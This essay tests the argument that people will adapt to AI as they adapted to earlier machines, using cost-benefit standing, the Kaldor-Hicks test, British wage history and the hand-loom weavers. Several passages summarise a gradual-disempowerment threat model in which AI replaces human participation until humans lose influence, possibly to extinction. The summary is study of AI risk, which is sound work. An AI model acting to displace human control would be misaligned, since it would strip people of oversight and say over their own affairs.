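# Nation, class or species: who counts when we ask whether people adapted to new technology

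## The argument from past adaptation and the choice of unit

The argument from past adaptation is that humanity will adapt to artificial intelligence (AI) because societies adapted to earlier technologies. People who make it usually point to the Industrial Revolution, the shift from hand work to machine production that began in eighteenth-century Britain, or to later machines such as the railway and the tractor. These changes put a great many people out of work and contemporaries feared disaster, but the countries concerned ended up far richer. Whether "people" adapted is a harder question, because the answer depends on which people are meant. A country can prosper while one of its trades collapses, and machines in one country can destroy a trade in another.

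### The argument and its premises

Several writers made the argument in the fall of 2026. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, granted that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but concluded from history that technology makes lives better. Virk (2026), in *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs*, called mass unemployment from AI a myth with a kernel of truth. Virk expects some jobs to disappear, but argues that people who expect all of them to disappear overlook how technology raises productivity and reallocates work. The Washington Examiner's *AI is going to be wonderful* probably makes the boldest version of the argument, claiming that all previous technological advances "elevated the human condition" and that AI will do so for the same reason.

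In *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Polemic Paine (2026) answered Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic and had predicted that nearly everyone on earth would become permanently unemployable. Polemic Paine replied that the Luddites smashed knitting frames and the economist John Maynard Keynes feared in 1930 that technology would leave people without work, but on both occasions "the human race went off and found something else to do". A laborer digging railway cuttings in the 1830s could have foreseen that the coaching inns would lose their trade, but he would almost certainly not have foreseen the package holiday or the commuter suburb.

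Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Earlier technologies, such as the railway and the tractor, destroyed much of the work that people then did.
2. People adapted: they found other work and in the end lived better than before.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter for adaptation.
4. Therefore people will adapt to AI, and in the end live better than before.

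Much of the current dispute concerns premise 3. According to Schneider and Vipond's *The Past and Future of Work* (2023), pessimists mainly argue that AI will outcompete human labor in all work, including any new work it creates. Premise 2 receives less scrutiny. Schneider and Vipond found that writers on the future of work rarely go beyond simplistic histories of British industrialization, and so are too optimistic about how earlier shocks turned out.

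Premise 2 also uses the word "people" ambiguously, and the argument works only if the word means the same thing in the premise and the conclusion. Polemic Paine points out that about nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790 and that under 2 percent do today. That is evidence about one nation, but the conclusion is about the human race. A reader needs some further reason to think that AI will affect humanity as the tractor affected the United States, since it might instead affect humanity as the tractor affected farm hands or horses.

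### The unit of judgment

The unit of judgment is the person or group whose fate decides whether a technological change counts as a success. It can be a person, a trade, a class, a nation, a people or a species. Economists call much the same problem "standing" in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses to see which are larger. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. Their difficult cases included foreigners, criminals, future generations and nonhuman entities. They thought analysts should treat such cases more openly, even if they could not always resolve them. Decades later, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, still found that most government agencies offer permissive or vague guidance.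 They divided the problem into where the jurisdiction ends, who inside it counts, and which of those people's preferences count (whether to include a taste for something harmfully addictive, for instance).

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the whole species as its unit. Its hypothesis is that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. The paper observes that these systems now serve human wants fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought. AI able to do nearly all human work, including the thinking, would end that dependence. Humans could then lose influence without a sudden takeover. Firms that hand decisions to AI would outcompete firms that keep humans in charge, states would come to live off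 taxes on AI profits instead of wages, and a loss of influence in one system would make the others harder to defend. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but steer less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. They think the process could end in extinction. They also address the argument from past adaptation, replying that the good record so far depended on economies and states needing human participation.

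### Ten weavers, ninety compatriots and a hundred people abroad

An invented example, which borrows its trade from Britain's hand-loom weavers, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. A nation has a hundred people. Ten weave by hand and have a real wage, meaning pay measured by what it can buy, of 3.0. The other ninety have a real wage of 1.5. Then a mechanical loom makes cloth cheaper. The pay of the ninety buys more, so their real wage rises to 2.0, while the weavers' real wage falls to 0.8. Another hundred people abroad, who also depended on selling cloth, lose customers to the machine, and their real wage falls from 1.0 to 0.7.

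| Unit of judgment | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten weavers | 3.0 | 0.8 | −73% |
| Their ninety compatriots | 1.5 | 2.0 | +33% |
| The nation (100 people) | 1.65 | 1.88 | +14% |
| The hundred people abroad | 1.0 | 0.7 | −30% |
| Everyone (200 people) | 1.325 | 1.29 | −3% |

In this example, it is true both that the nation adapted and that every weaver lost nearly three quarters of his income. Ninety gains of 0.5 total 45 and ten losses of 2.2 total 22, so the average rises to 1.88, and nobody could tell from that figure that the weavers existed. Economists would call the weavers a displaced group, meaning people whose work or livelihood a new technology replaces or destroys. The smaller such a group is relative to the unit, the more its members can lose without noticeably lowering the average.

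Defenders of technological progress sometimes acknowledge that its benefits are uneven. An opinion writer in The Washington Times (2026) called worries about unequal wealth and opportunity under AI reasonable, but said the history of progress is full of such disparities. Schneider and Vipond likewise note that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones in aggregate over the last two hundred years, but that workers went through spells of unemployment and saw their skills lose value along the way.

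Groups also outlive their members. Suppose all ten weavers live in one town, so its average drops from 3.0 to 0.8. Forty years later the weavers are dead, and ten young people who never learned to weave earn 3.2 there in a new trade. The town has recovered, although none of the weavers did. Unlike a cohort (the people born, or entering work, in the same years), nations, towns and trades can recover this way because new members keep arriving. The gain to the young is real, but it does nothing for the incumbents, the people already working in the trade when the machine arrived.

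Polemic Paine describes a farmer of 1790 who cannot picture the jobs of his great-great-grandchildren, among them dog groomers and iPhone repairers. The farmer lived too early to benefit from those jobs or to be hurt by the tractor. Schneider and Vipond argue that the full effects of technology on labor appear only over the long run, and they want studies to cover the life cycles of workers as well as those of technologies. Both matter because a growing nation looks better over a longer period, while fewer of its original members remain in it.

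The result also depends on whether people abroad are counted. Within the nation, the average rises to 1.88. Including the hundred people abroad makes the average fall, because their losses (30 in all) exceed the nation's net gain (23). With seventy-six people abroad instead of a hundred, the combined total would still have risen slightly. The pattern is familiar from policy analysis. Gayer and Viscusi (2016) observe that a policy can produce benefits at home by imposing costs on foreigners, and give defense and border protection as examples.

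In climate policy, the choice of whom to count can greatly change the estimate of harm. According to one estimate in the Mercatus Center's *Why conservatives and libertarians should think globally about environmental policy*, a ton of carbon dioxide does about 7 to 23 percent of its worldwide harm within the United States. An analyst who counts only Americans therefore omits more than three quarters of the damage, even if the calculations are correct.

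When a poor group dies out, the nation can appear better off. Suppose the ten weavers starve. The remaining ninety people have 2.0 each, so the nation's average rises from 1.88 to 2.0 without anyone getting a raise, and its gain since before the loom becomes 21 percent instead of 14. With a poverty line at 1.0, the poverty rate falls from one in ten to zero. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007) call it a glaring paradox that all the commonly used measures show less poverty when a poor person dies of it, and they propose measures that correct for this. Baland, Decerf and Cassan, in *Too young to die*, calculated that leaving out premature deaths understates total deprivation in the world in 2014 by at least 30 percent, and that including them can reverse the apparent trend in a country.

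When a whole people or species dies out, it has no living members left to include in an average. Anyone who says that "we" always came through belongs to a line that survived. The remark may still be true, but survivors would make it no matter how many other groups had died out.

### Whether the winners could pay, and whether they do

Economists have a standard test for judging a change that helps some people and harms others. Nicholas Kaldor proposed it in 1939, and Hicks took it up the same year in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if those who gain from it could in theory compensate those who lose and still be better off (Feldman, *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*). Kaldor's own example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain. The repeal harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. The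 test is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to weigh one person's happiness against another's.

In the invented nation, the loom passes the test. If each of the ninety gave up 0.25 a year and the weavers shared the money, the ninety would keep 1.75, more than the 1.5 they started with, and each weaver would have 3.05, slightly more than before. The loom and the transfer together would be what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. But the test requires only that such a transfer be possible, so the loom passes even if nobody makes the transfer and the weavers stay at 0.8. Kaldor, whom Feldman quotes, regarded actual payment as "a political question" on which an economist, as an economist, could hardly give an opinion.

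The choice of unit also affects the test. If we count people abroad, losses total 52 and gains 45, so no transfer could fully compensate everyone who loses, and the same loom fails the test.

The Kaldor-Hicks test also has a technical weakness. The example uses a single quantity, pay, which can be summed without contradiction, but real economies have many goods whose relative prices change. Feldman recounts a result that the economist Tibor Scitovsky published in 1941. When a change brings more of one good and less of another, the gainers may be able to compensate the losers, yet those who would gain from undoing the change may also be able to compensate those who would lose from going back. By the test, each situation is then better than the other. Mechanization shifts relative prices a good deal (cloth against bread, for example), so the problem is a realistic one.

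Hicks wrote that reforms had usually gone through amid a clash of interests and without compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think that winners must always compensate losers. In a footnote he considered the view that losers deserve nothing because they ought to have allowed for the risk, and judged it probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. A weaver, however, may not have been able to allow for a loom that nobody had built yet. Hicks added that economists who always accepted this excuse would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways.

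A rise in national income is evidence that the nation could have looked after its weavers, but not that it did. Evidence of actual compensation has to come from other sources, such as tax records, records of poor relief, and accounts of what the displaced people lived on.

### Survival, living standard and say

The example tracks little besides income. For every historical group, from British factory workers to draft horses, three things are worth tracking: survival, both of the group and of its members; material living standard, meaning their food, clothing and housing; and say over their own affairs, meaning how much they can still decide about the way they live. A group can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Washington Examiner columnist sets aside the possibility that AI might exterminate people as science fiction and promises richer lives and shorter working days, which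 is a forecast about living standard. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment as a condition in which people are alive and comfortable but have lost their say.

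## Britain as a nation in the Industrial Revolution

By 1870 Britain was much richer than in 1770, and its workers were on average richer too. In 1830 it was far less clear that workers had gained much. Friedrich Engels, who spent two years in Manchester in the early 1840s, wrote that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, quotes this remark and argues that it described the preceding decades rather well, although wages began to climb at about the time Engels wrote it. Historians still disagree about how much workers gained and when, a dispute known as the standard-of-living debate.

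### Output, population and pay

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020, published in a journal in 2022) probably has the most useful national figures. Crafts compares output per worker, taken from a reconstruction of British national income by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015), with Allen's series for the real earnings of manual workers. The table shows how much each rose from 1770 to different end years.

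| Closing year | Output per worker | Real earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | +14% | +9% |
| 1820 | +16% | +12% |
| 1830 | +25% | +14% |
| 1840 | +44% | +27% |
| 1850 | +54% | +49% |
| 1860 | +64% | +55% |

Pay rose by 14 percent between 1770 and 1830, or about a fifth of one percent a year. By 1850 it was nearly half above its 1770 level, a rise almost as large as that in output. These series end in 1860, but Allen puts real wage growth at 1.61 percent a year from 1860 to 1900. If the 1860s were typical of that period, earnings in 1870 were roughly 80 percent above their 1770 level.

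Meanwhile, annual population growth rose from about 0.36 percent between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent between 1770 and 1820. The workforce nearly tripled between 1770 and 1860, according to the growth rates in Crafts (2021), *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*. In earlier centuries, such growth would have cut wages sharply, because more people had to live off the same land. The older economy could apparently support population growth of a little under half a percent a year before wages fell. Crafts calculates that the extra people alive by 1820 would once have cut real wages by about 25 percent, but wages rose by 12 percent. Crafts therefore suggests that slow wage growth may count as a good outcome.

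It seems fair to judge the British economy against the alternative of falling wages, but a laborer in 1820 would have had little reason to take comfort in that comparison, because his pay bought only slightly more than his grandfather's had.

### Allen's account of the pause

Allen calls the lag of wages behind output "Engels' pause". By his estimates, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage 123 percent. The lag was worst from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63 percent a year and the real wage didn't grow.

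The figures for 1780 to 1840 became well known, and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey used them in a 2019 book as a warning about AI, but they need correcting. Crafts found that Allen's method, applied correctly, gives a 39 percent rise in output per worker, and the newer national accounts give almost exactly the same. The 12 percent rise in pay comes from an older wage index. With the cost-of-living index that Allen prefers, the rise is 18 percent. Output per worker therefore rose about twice as much as pay, compared with nearly four times as much in the original figures.

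Allen explains the pause by a growing scarcity of capital, which includes the houses and streets of the new towns as well as mills and machines. An invention that lets one spinner do the work of several affects the economy much as extra spinners would, because it leaves less capital for each effective worker. Employers couldn't easily make do with less capital, since every new urban job required housing and infrastructure, and most trades offered little choice of tools. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how readily employers swap one for the other when relative prices change, was about 0.2 in 1810. At a value of 1, capital's growing scarcity would have left its share of income unchanged, but at 0.2 scarcity pushes the share up. In Allen's data, the profit rate rose from near 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent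 by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits went from about a fifth of national income to more than two fifths.

Higher profits then paid for more capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so new investment had to come out of profits and rents. Allen estimates that

$$\frac{I}{Y} = 0.196\,\phi_K + 0.138\,\phi_T$$

where $I/Y$ is investment as a share of national income, $\phi_K$ is the share going to profits and $\phi_T$ the share going to land rents. In other words, capitalists saved about 20 percent of their income and landlords about 14 percent. Moving ten percentage points of national income from wages to profits would therefore raise investment by about two points. Actual investment rose from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. Around mid-century, capital was at last growing as fast as the effective supply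 of labor, and wages started to rise in line with productivity. If Allen is right, the pause ended because of the very profits that had gone to capitalists while it lasted.

He fitted this model to the division of income in only 1770 and 1860, and it still placed the turn in wages at about the right date. When he held productivity growth in the model at its pre-industrial rate, the economy didn't grow and inequality didn't change. When he removed population growth instead, wages rose almost in step with output and the pause disappeared. But population growth can't explain the pause on its own, because it continued at much the same pace after 1860 while wages rose.

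Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, all of which made food expensive. Allen suggests that these may have been incidental, since his model reproduces the pause without them. This is some evidence for his view, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can reproduce the pause even if it leaves out some of the causes.

### How much did wages rise?

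Historians are unsure what workers earned in this period and what their purchases cost. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) made new estimates of both for male and female manual workers in Britain from 1770 to 1870. After adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependants each worker supported and the costs of living in towns, he found that the standard of living of the average working-class family rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. This is much gloomier than the table above, partly because the table covers only earnings and does not account for how many people lived on them.

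*The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005) uses the wages of building workers. These wages track one kind of worker over eight centuries, but they may be a poor guide to the pay of mill hands or farm laborers. In Clark's data, real wages show no trend before 1800. A later version of his series, which Crafts cites, shows them rising 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, faster than output per worker. Another series, based on the pay of workers hired by the year, shows a rise of 35 percent.

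Allen traces Clark's optimism about wages mainly to a different price index. In *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen compared the components of Clark's index with Feinstein's and concluded that some of Clark's changes improved the index but many made it worse. An index combining the best parts of both was much closer to Feinstein's. Clark also believes that output grew more slowly than most historians think, which makes the workers' share of the gains look larger. Allen objects to the rent evidence behind this estimate, which comes from new lettings. During the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars, new tenants paid more than the average tenant, so the method overstates property income around 1801 and understates growth afterward.

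Allen is a party to this dispute, but Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the more optimistic wage data. Allen found that even Clark's series contains a pause, though a shallower one. Wages probably grew slowly for several decades, but the exact amount is less certain.

### Did the gains go to capital?

Crafts accepts Allen's wage data but disputes what Allen infers from them. Suppose a mill owner pays a constant weekly wage while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The worker can buy no more bread than before, but the owner must sell twice as much cloth to pay him. Labor's share of national income depends on wages relative to the price of what workers produce, so Crafts divided money wages by the price of national output instead of the cost of living. This "product wage" rose 40 percent between 1770 and 1840, close to the 44 percent rise in output per worker.

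Labor's share of national income hardly fell. Crafts puts it at 55.8 percent in 1800 and 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen's 2009 estimates had it dropping to 44.4 percent. Allen later used tables from the period that listed incomes by social class, and found a share of 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. Profits grew from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but land rents shrank from 22 percent to under 9, so much of the redistribution was from landowners to businessmen.

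This evidence seriously weakens Allen's mechanism, which needs a large shift of income away from labor. The gap in living standards remains, because workers consumed goods such as bread, not the mix of goods that made up national output. Some of the difference went to foreign customers, who got cheap British cotton at the expense of some foreign producers. The ratio of Britain's export prices to its import prices fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840 (1880 = 100), so a given quantity of exports bought little more than half as many imports as before.

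Crafts mainly seeks to explain why productivity grew so slowly in an age of famous inventions. He argues that the inventions at first affected only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. It added 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt patented his engine. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution does not give economists a precedent for AI rapidly shifting income from labor to capital.

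More recent work also favors population over profits as the explanation. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, started from the relationship between wages and population before industry. Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved England's population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were back almost where they had been in 1300. From such swings one can estimate how far extra workers depress wages, and treat what remains as productivity growth. In its simplest form the equation is

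$$w_t = \phi + a_t - \alpha l_t$$

where $w$, $a$ and $l$ are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, $\phi$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ measures the downward pressure of numbers on pay. The full model adds capital and lets land matter less as steam spreads. It has productivity growing about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860, and it attributes the pause to rapid population growth.

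Allen and Bouscasse and colleagues, however, are explaining somewhat different wage patterns. The 2025 study uses Clark's wages for unskilled builders, which stagnate in the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800, just when Allen's stop growing. In both models, though, wages would have been much higher without the surge in population.

### Death rates and heights

Higher pay is worth less if people have to live somewhere that makes them ill to earn it. In work published in 1981, E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield estimated from parish registers that English life expectancy at birth rose from about 35 years in the early 1780s to about 40 in the late 1820s. It then barely changed until the 1870s, although wages began to rise quickly during those decades.

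Factory towns were unhealthy, but it is hard to blame them for the rise in deaths in nineteenth-century Britain, because deaths rose in villages too. In *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, Davenport (2020) compared British towns with European and American cities and with some rural populations, and found good evidence of a widespread rise in mortality in the second quarter of the century. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney had argued that there was a crisis specifically in the industrial and manufacturing cities between about 1830 and 1850. Davenport's reply to them, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2021), found no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy. Mortality among young children did rise, but it rose in the countryside as well as in towns, and this lasted until the 1860s.

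Adult height reflects food and illness in childhood, so historians have also used it to check the wage data. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used the records of military recruits. They found that heights rose for men born up to about the 1820s and fell for men born over the next few decades. John Komlos used similar records and thought the decline had begun in the eighteenth century. The army turned short men away, and Komlos corrected for this differently than Floud, Wachter and Gregory did. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz (2017) pressed a more awkward problem, which is that recruits were volunteers. When civilian jobs improve, tall and healthy men are less likely to enlist, so soldiers can get shorter even if the population does not. The height data fit a pessimistic view of the mid-nineteenth century, but they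 are too fragile to support much of the argument.

### Working lives and political reform

The sixty years from 1780 to 1840 are one and a half working lives, if a working life runs from age ten to age fifty. On the earnings series in the table, a worker who started in 1790 and stopped in 1830 would have seen average real pay rise by less than 5 percent, while one who started in 1830 would have seen it rise 35 percent by 1860. These are changes in the national average, and an individual's pay also rises and falls with age. Most of the people who enjoyed the later gains belonged to different cohorts from those who had worked through the earlier decades of slow growth.

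Some protections for workers came before the wage rise. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, lifted the ban in 1824, and restricted unions again in 1825. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and provided for inspectors to enforce the rule. In the 1840s, as wages began to rise, Parliament repealed the Corn Laws and limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours of work a day.

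The vote came later. The Reform Act of 1832 enfranchised much of the middle class but left out nearly all workers. In 1839, 1842 and 1848, Parliament rejected mass petitions from the Chartists, who demanded the vote for all men. Many urban working men gained the vote only in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status in 1871. Women first gained the vote in 1918, and gained it on the same terms as men in 1928.

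Wages had been rising for roughly a quarter of a century before large numbers of urban working men could vote, and for more than forty years before the Reform Act of 1884 extended the vote to many farm laborers and miners. The vote therefore can't have started the rise, and Allen's model reproduces it without including politics. Reform may have mattered more for things that wage data don't measure, such as hours and child labor. This history gives some support to the argument from past adaptation, since living standards recovered without workers first winning political power. But British employers needed those workers throughout, and Kulveit and colleagues expect advanced AI to remove that need.

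### What the national average leaves out

Even the pessimistic estimates show that average real earnings were higher in 1860 than in 1770, while the workforce nearly tripled. This is good evidence against the view that machines permanently impoverished British workers as a group. It is weaker evidence about any particular worker, because people moved up and down the earnings scale. By Allen's later count, which Crafts reports, lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846, while workers' families stayed at about 61 percent. A new clerk's salary raises the national average whether or not the clerk's family had lost work to machines.

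According to the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, real wages grew fastest in industrial areas, for farm and service workers as well as factory workers. Laborers elsewhere gained less than the national average.

Wages also exclude what households made or grew for themselves. Burnette (2025), in *How not to measure the standard of living*, used detailed accounts of nineteenth-century European families to add this home production to their income. British men earned far more than men elsewhere in Europe, but the British advantage in material consumption was only about half as large as the advantage in male wages. If British families gave up home production as they moved into paid work, a series based on men's wages will also overstate their progress over time.

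In most of these figures, "Britain" means England, Wales and Scotland. Ireland was part of the same state from 1801, and about a million people died there in the famine that began in 1845, during the decade when British real wages rose fastest. Mechanization did not cause the famine, but a historian studying the whole United Kingdom could hardly call the 1840s the decade when the nation's fortunes turned for the better. The British averages also include the hand-loom weavers, whose pay had collapsed by 1830.

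## Hand-loom weavers and the power loom

The hand-loom weavers are probably the best-known losers of the Industrial Revolution, but for about twenty years they gained from it. Around 1770 a cotton weaver in Lancashire earned roughly as much as a building laborer. In the good years around 1800 he earned two or three times as much as a laborer, and by the mid-nineteenth century only a quarter to a third as much. These comparisons come from *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2016), which argues that the good years helped bring about the power loom, which then ended them.

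### How cheap yarn made weavers prosperous

To make cotton cloth, workers spin raw cotton into yarn and then weave the yarn. Machines transformed spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, estimate that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labor in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Nobody yet had a useful machine for weaving, so weavers had to turn all this cheap yarn into cloth on hand looms. The number of hand-loom weavers rose from about 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and peaked at nearly a quarter of a million between 1810 and 1820. Allen estimates that one in ten British men wove cotton in the early nineteenth century.

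Most weavers worked at home. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece, which allows Allen to work out what weavers earned from the price of cloth:

$$\text{weekly income} = (\text{price} - \text{yarn} - \text{manufacturer's costs and income}) \times \text{pieces per week}$$

A good weaver finished about two 29-yard pieces of standard printing cloth a week. The results agree fairly well with the wages contemporaries reported, and suggest that the "golden age" was uneven. Weavers of coarse cloth did well around 1780, but by the end of that decade their pay had fallen back to near a laborer's. The long boom began only in the late 1790s.

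Allen calls the extra pay a rent, meaning a premium weavers could charge because their skill was scarce. But Acemoglu and Johnson describe weaving as easy to learn and cheap to enter, and many former spinners took it up. Pay could stay high only while demand for weaving grew faster than the number of weavers.

### Why a slow machine was good enough

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built a power loom after a conversation on holiday in 1784. He spent about £30,000 trying to perfect it and never made a profit from it. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803, but it was slower than a good hand-loom weaver. Loom speed is usually measured in picks per minute, a pick being one pass of the shuttle that carries the thread across the cloth. A good hand-loom weaver made 100 picks a minute while actually weaving, but he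 spent about a third of his time setting up and mending broken threads, so he averaged 65. Horrocks's loom averaged 35.

The power loom could compete at that speed partly because mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women for less than hand-loom weavers earned. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, also patented in 1803, helped too. It stiffened the yarn with flour paste before the yarn went on the loom, so one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms.

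Allen asks how fast a power loom had to be before a mill owner would buy it. He models a mill of 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build and equip, using the average prices of 1800 to 1814. The rate of return $r$ is the value that solves

$$K = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{pq - \text{costs}}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $K$ is the cost of the mill, $p$ the price of a piece of cloth and $q$ the number of pieces the mill makes in a year. A faster loom raises $q$ without adding much to the wage bill, because a weaver minds two looms whatever their speed. Investors expected a return of 10 to 15 percent. With a dressing machine, the model mill earned that at 36 to 38 picks a minute, very close to the 35 of Horrocks's loom. At 30 picks the return would have been minus 11 percent.

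Allen then removes the boom from the model. If weavers had earned only a building laborer's wage, hand-woven cloth would have sold for 249 pence a piece instead of 279, and a power loom would have had to reach about 64 picks to be worth buying. (Without the dressing machine, it would have needed about 80.)

An 11 percent fall in price nearly doubles the speed required because most of the price went on yarn and other costs that came with every piece. In a rough calculation from Allen's cost figures, yarn took about 189 pence of the price, and coal, flour, preparing the yarn and other per-piece costs took about 16 more. That left 74 pence a piece at the higher price and 44 at the lower one to cover the weavers' wages, the building and the machines. At the lower price, a mill therefore had to make nearly 1.7 times as many pieces to cover those expenses, which raises the required speed from 38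 picks to about 64.

Looms did reach that speed by about 1820, but manufacturers got there by running slower looms at a profit and improving them as they went. Without weavers' high pay during the boom, somebody would have had to finance the same improvements with no income from the machine. Allen concludes that the power loom might never have been invented, which seems too strong; it seems more likely that it would have come later. Cartwright spent much of his fortune in years when weavers earned little more than laborers, so high pay can't have been the only thing that attracted inventors.

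Allen's test case is the linen industry of Ulster, in the north of Ireland. Power looms built for cotton could weave linen with small modifications, and Ulster had close enough ties to Britain that its manufacturers must have known about them. In the 1840s the manufacturers still had their linen woven by hand, because a man in Ireland would do the work for a shilling a day. The famine then killed or drove out a large part of the population, wages rose, and power weaving spread quickly in the 1850s.

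This is good evidence that cheap labor delays the adoption of a machine. It is weaker evidence about invention, since Ulster's manufacturers could buy a loom others had already developed. Looms also sped up over the same period, from about 100 picks a minute in 1836 to 200 in 1860, so wages were not the only thing that changed.

### The collapse in pay

Acemoglu and Johnson bring together the main figures on the number of weavers, their pay and the spread of the power loom. Pay is in old pence, at 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound.

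| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75 pence (1830) | 100,000 (1833) |

Most of the fall in pay came before power looms were common. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and in 1820 it still had only one for every seventeen hand-loom weavers. Even allowing for the longer hours worked in mills, machines were probably weaving no more than about a tenth of the country's cotton cloth in 1820. By then, weavers' real wages had more than halved since 1806.

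Much of the early fall must therefore have had other causes, probably overcrowding. The trade gained about 56,000 weavers between 1806 and 1820. The politician John Bowring later told Parliament that newcomers to the manufacturing towns, especially the Irish, learned weaving quickly and that an ordinary loom cost little. The power loom mattered far more after 1820. The number of power looms grew sevenfold in thirteen years, and weavers' pay dropped by another quarter by 1830. Mills could now meet any boom in demand for cloth that might once have rescued the hand-loom weavers.

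A parliamentary committee of 1835 tried to measure the fall in weavers' pay by the food it could buy. It worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy if he spent his whole week's pay on one of them, and averaged the four amounts. The average was 281 pounds in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Cheap potatoes accounted for most of the 281 pounds, and the figure for flour was only 100. John Maxwell, who led the weavers' case in the House of Commons, mistakenly said that a weaver of 1797 could buy 281 pounds of flour.

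Weavers were asking for help, so they had some reason to exaggerate. One skeptical member of Parliament said that a weaver's whole family could earn about 25 shillings a week, more than a farm laborer. But Acemoglu and Johnson point out that observers with no sympathy for the weavers also described their poverty, and most opponents of the relief bill accepted that the distress was severe. Emerson Tennent, who represented Belfast, remembered the city's weavers' quarter for its whitewashed houses and little flower gardens. A weaver had once made 15 to 25 shillings a week by working eight to ten hours a day. By 1835 he made about 4 to 6 shillings a week, with his whole family working fourteen to sixteen hours a day.

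### Petitions, and who paid for progress

The weavers mostly asked Parliament for a minimum wage. Committees rejected the idea in 1808 and 1811, and weavers from Stockport tried again in 1823, with a petition that also complained about machinery. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Mr. Attwood, the member who presented the petition, disagreed with its proposed remedies but thought the weavers' request for compensation raised a serious question. He also thought it was no answer to tell them that machinery benefited the community at large, which they didn't deny.

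In April 1826, during a deep slump in the cotton trade, some weavers in east Lancashire joined crowds that went from mill to mill breaking power looms. According to The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, the weavers' way of life in the area had been torn apart by the end of the slump and never fully recovered.

Others kept petitioning. In 1834 Hansard recorded a petition from Bolton with 10,000 signatures, one from the town's magistrates and clergy, and another from 45 manufacturers. The manufacturers wanted a minimum wage because rivals who cut pay could undersell them and reduce the value of their stock. The Commons appointed a select committee that year and reappointed it in 1835. The committee blamed machinery, wartime taxes, changes to the currency that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn, and competition among employers working on low profits.

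Maxwell then asked leave to introduce a bill to regulate weavers' wages, and the House refused by 129 votes to 41. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *hand loom weavers*, Bowring argued that a legal wage would drive capital out of hand weaving and give "a new premium to the power-loom". Allen's model suggests that he was right. Expensive hand labor had made even Horrocks's slow loom worth buying, and the looms of the mid-1830s were almost three times as fast. A minimum wage might have helped the weavers who kept their work, but it would probably have reduced their number.

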